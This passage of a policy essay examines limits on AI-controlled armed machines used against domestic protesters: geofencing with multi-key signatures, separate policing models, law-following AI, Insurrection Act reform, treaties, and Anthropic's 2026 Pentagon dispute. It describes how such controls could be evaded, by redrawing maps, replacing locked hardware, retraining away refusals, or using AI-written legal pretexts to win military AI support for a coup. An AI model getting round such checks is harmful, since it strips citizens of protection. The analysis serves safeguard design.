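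Political limits on using troops are harder to separate from soldiers' unsuitability for crowd control, because leaders fear mishandling a crowd mostly for the political damage. In Minneapolis in 2026, criticism from his own party seems to have weighed on Trump more than any doubt about the soldiers on standby. But people object to soldiers in the streets partly because they fear someone will get shot. Machines that seldom shot anyone would reduce the political damage, but would not satisfy people who object on principle to using armed force against protesters.

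Legal limits also depend on people refusing unlawful orders. A judge's order stops a deployment because officers and officials obey the judge. If a president ignored the order and he alone controlled the machines, the ruling would not stop the deployment. People who trust the law therefore have reason to share the worry about obedient machines, even if they are not worried about adaptable ones.

The claim that AI removes a restraint by making forces better at policing holds only in the few cases where the law permits the deployment, the leader wants to avoid a fiasco, and nobody whose cooperation he needs objects on other grounds. Esper's preference for guardsmen over paratroopers in 2020 comes close to such a case, but it only affected which troops went.

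### Replacing an accidental barrier with a deliberate one

If soldiers' unfitness for policing crowds was a weak and bloody restraint, a government could replace it with something better. But somebody has the power to remove each of the proposed replacements. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the company limits, which the Pentagon has already got around, and the treaty, where the notice periods come from existing agreements.

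| Proposed limit | Who could undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Software lock against use at home | Whoever controls the software | Minutes to days, or longer if several institutions must agree |
| Separate approval for police use, under a department's own rules | The head of the department | A day |
| AI trained to refuse unlawful orders | Anyone able to retrain or replace the model | Days to months |
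| A company's contract terms | The customer, by changing supplier | About seven months in Anthropic's case |
| Act of Congress | Congress and the president together, though a president may evade it alone | Months or years to repeal, days to evade |
| Treaty | Any member government, by withdrawing | Often six months to a year |

### Locks on where a machine may fire

Davidson and colleagues suggested "a hard line against AI weapons firing on domestic citizens", which they called more speculative than their other ideas. Fully autonomous weapons could operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, only human soldiers could respond, and they could still refuse to fire.

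Forethought's 2026 post mentions geofencing as one way to prevent the use of armed machines at home. The machine compares its position with a stored map and does not fire inside the country's border. The weakness is that anyone who can edit the machine's settings can quickly redraw the map.

Engineers could slow that down with cryptographic signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that a machine can check. Suppose five institutions each hold a key, among them the Pentagon, a court and committees of both parties in Congress, and the machine accepts a new map only with three valid signatures. To send the machines into Chicago, a president would have to persuade or coerce at least two people outside his own administration. The power to refuse would lie with a few key holders instead of thousands of soldiers. The president could also order technicians to replace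 the locked computer, but that would take time and involve more people who might talk.

Exceptions would cause trouble too, because a president might well describe a protest as the work of foreign invaders. In Los Angeles, Trump relied on a law that covers invasion and rebellion. A lock that protects "citizens" would leave out immigrants, and one based on a national border would not have protected Palestinians in Hebron. The rule also covers only fully autonomous weapons, so it would have allowed the Hebron turret, where a soldier chose the targets.

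Davidson and colleagues partly anticipated quick refitting. They argued that robots built for other work should face similar limits if someone could quickly turn them into a military force, because a machine's abilities matter more than its intended function. They also want to divide command, either by giving each junior officer a small group of machines or by requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. They would hard-code an emergency off-switch so that it did not depend on the AI's judgment.

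### A separate model for police work

Another proposal assumes that machines will sometimes do police work and aims to make them good at it. Developers would train a policing version from a general model with no combat training, test it separately, and need new approval before anyone used it. California's AB 481, which made San Francisco's police publish and defend their plans for robots, is a small working example of the approval step.

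European law already contains a version of it. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. But according to the act's preamble, a military system used for law enforcement, even temporarily, comes under its rules. An army that sent a combat machine to a protest would then have to meet requirements that did not apply in war, unless its government called the protest a matter of national security.

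American approval would be weaker. Forethought's post notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that a defense secretary could rescind it at any time. A secretary could end an approval process just as easily if it rested on the same kind of document.

The two approaches also work against each other. If an army never builds a policing version, it will still be bad at handling crowds if its domestic lock fails, so the old barrier will still give whatever protection it gave before. An army with a tested policing version has lost that protection. But without one, a government in a panic might send the combat version with new instructions, which would put the people in the street in more danger. Each country has to decide which of these risks it fears more. The policing version is probably an acceptable risk in a country with independent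 courts and a free press, but in a dictatorship it would mostly help the dictator.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Law-following AI is the proposal that government AI systems should learn to obey the law as well as their instructions. Davidson and colleagues recommend it for armed machines, which would then refuse an unlawful order even from the head of state. They say today's military AI follows instructions and leaves the human operator to judge whether they are lawful.

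Lawful orders cause much of the harm. Ohio's governor could legally send the Guard to Kent State, and the state's plan told guardsmen to load their rifles. If a president invoked the Insurrection Act, a machine trained to follow the law would go wherever he sent it and object only if told to use more force than the rules allow. Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing two days before the government declared martial law. A machine that checked only for legality might have obeyed after the declaration.

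A machine built to follow the law would face worse trouble in a constitutional crisis, when institutions disagree about what the law is. Davidson and colleagues imagine robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no guidance on which comes first. They also think a leader could use AI to write legal justifications that get military AI systems to support a coup. Someone would have to decide in advance whether the machine obeys a court or a president, and each would want to be the one it obeys.

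Retraining could also remove the trait quickly. Davidson and colleagues warn that any fine-tuning might produce a model that acts against its original rules, and researchers fine-tune models all the time. One safeguard they suggest is to compute a digital fingerprint from a model's weights, store copies of the fingerprint in several places, and regularly check that the model still matches it. This can detect tampering but not prevent it, and it helps only if the people who hold the copies are allowed to inspect the machines.

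### Statutes, oversight and a treaty

Davidson and colleagues observe that laws are harder to establish than company policies but also harder to remove. That favors writing limits into statute. *Reforming the Insurrection Act to Guard Against Abuse* (2023) proposes replacing the act with a law that defines the president's power more tightly and adds checks on it. Mary McCord's *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (September 2026) describes the existing powers as outdated and open to abuse, and calls for one modern statute with enforceable limits and review by judges.

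Joshua Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference*, thinks reform must be bolder. He would delete the trigger that lets a president act when unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce the laws, end judges' deference, and limit the protective power.

These proposals would apply to both soldiers and machines, because they restrict the person who gives the order. They don't depend on whether either is fit for police work, so reconfiguration can't weaken them. They would be hard to pass, because Trump would have to sign a law that reduces his own power, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Court review can also be slow. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the Los Angeles deployment more than sixteen months after it began, long after the soldiers had left.

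Forethought's post proposes smaller changes that could be added to bills Congress has to pass every year, such as the defense authorization bill. These changes would require agencies to log how they use AI, use software to report suspicious behavior to oversight bodies, let national security whistleblowers talk to Congress, and give GAO more capacity for audits. The post argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people because they produce records automatically. It also expected closer oversight if the president's opponents won Congress, which they did in November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. A later Congress could drop these rules just as easily in the next year's bill.

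Human Rights Watch wants an international treaty on autonomous weapons. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that these weapons threaten rights in policing as well as in war. The two groups doubted that a machine could calm a frightened person or make the judgments that the law requires of police before they use deadly force. They also warned that fear of such machines might keep people away from protests, and that victims would struggle to hold anyone responsible.

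Better AI may resolve the doubts about whether machines have good enough judgment. But however well the machines behaved, people would still be afraid to protest, and the report's objection that it violates human dignity for a machine to decide to kill would still apply. A treaty based on those two reasons would take longer to become outdated, but it would bind only the governments that joined, and they could leave. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were quitting the ban on landmines, which requires only six months' notice.

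### The limits Anthropic sought from the Pentagon

The best test so far of a limit imposed by a company came in 2026. The American military was widely using Anthropic's model Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and the Pentagon wanted suppliers to permit "any lawful use". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

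Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was not reliable enough and could not be trusted to show the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. He was writing about war rather than policing, and he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. This objection would no longer apply if the technology improved enough, whereas his objection to mass surveillance, that it is incompatible with democratic values, still would.

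The government also has a serious case. Elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to voters for military decisions. Amodei wrote that such decisions belong to the department, and Anthropic later said its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operations. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could endanger missions.

In March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Trump banned the company's products across the government. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the designation unprecedented, and Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in business. Since June, according to Constantin, a memo from the president has required suppliers to get the government's consent before they switch off, weaken or alter any model on which troops rely. A company would therefore need the government's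 agreement to add a lock against domestic use to a model already in military hands.

The courts split over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views, calling the measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). But her order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and buy from another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

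On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that it probably would.

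The Pentagon could avoid the limits without winning in court. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish that month. The refusal set it back perhaps seven months and caused some inconvenience. Limits that every major developer adopted would be harder to avoid, but any supplier willing to accept "any lawful use" would have a large potential customer.

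Even if the Pentagon had accepted both exceptions, they would have done little to protect a crowd. They covered mass surveillance and weapons that choose their own targets, so they would not have barred a soldier from firing a remote-controlled gun from above a protest.
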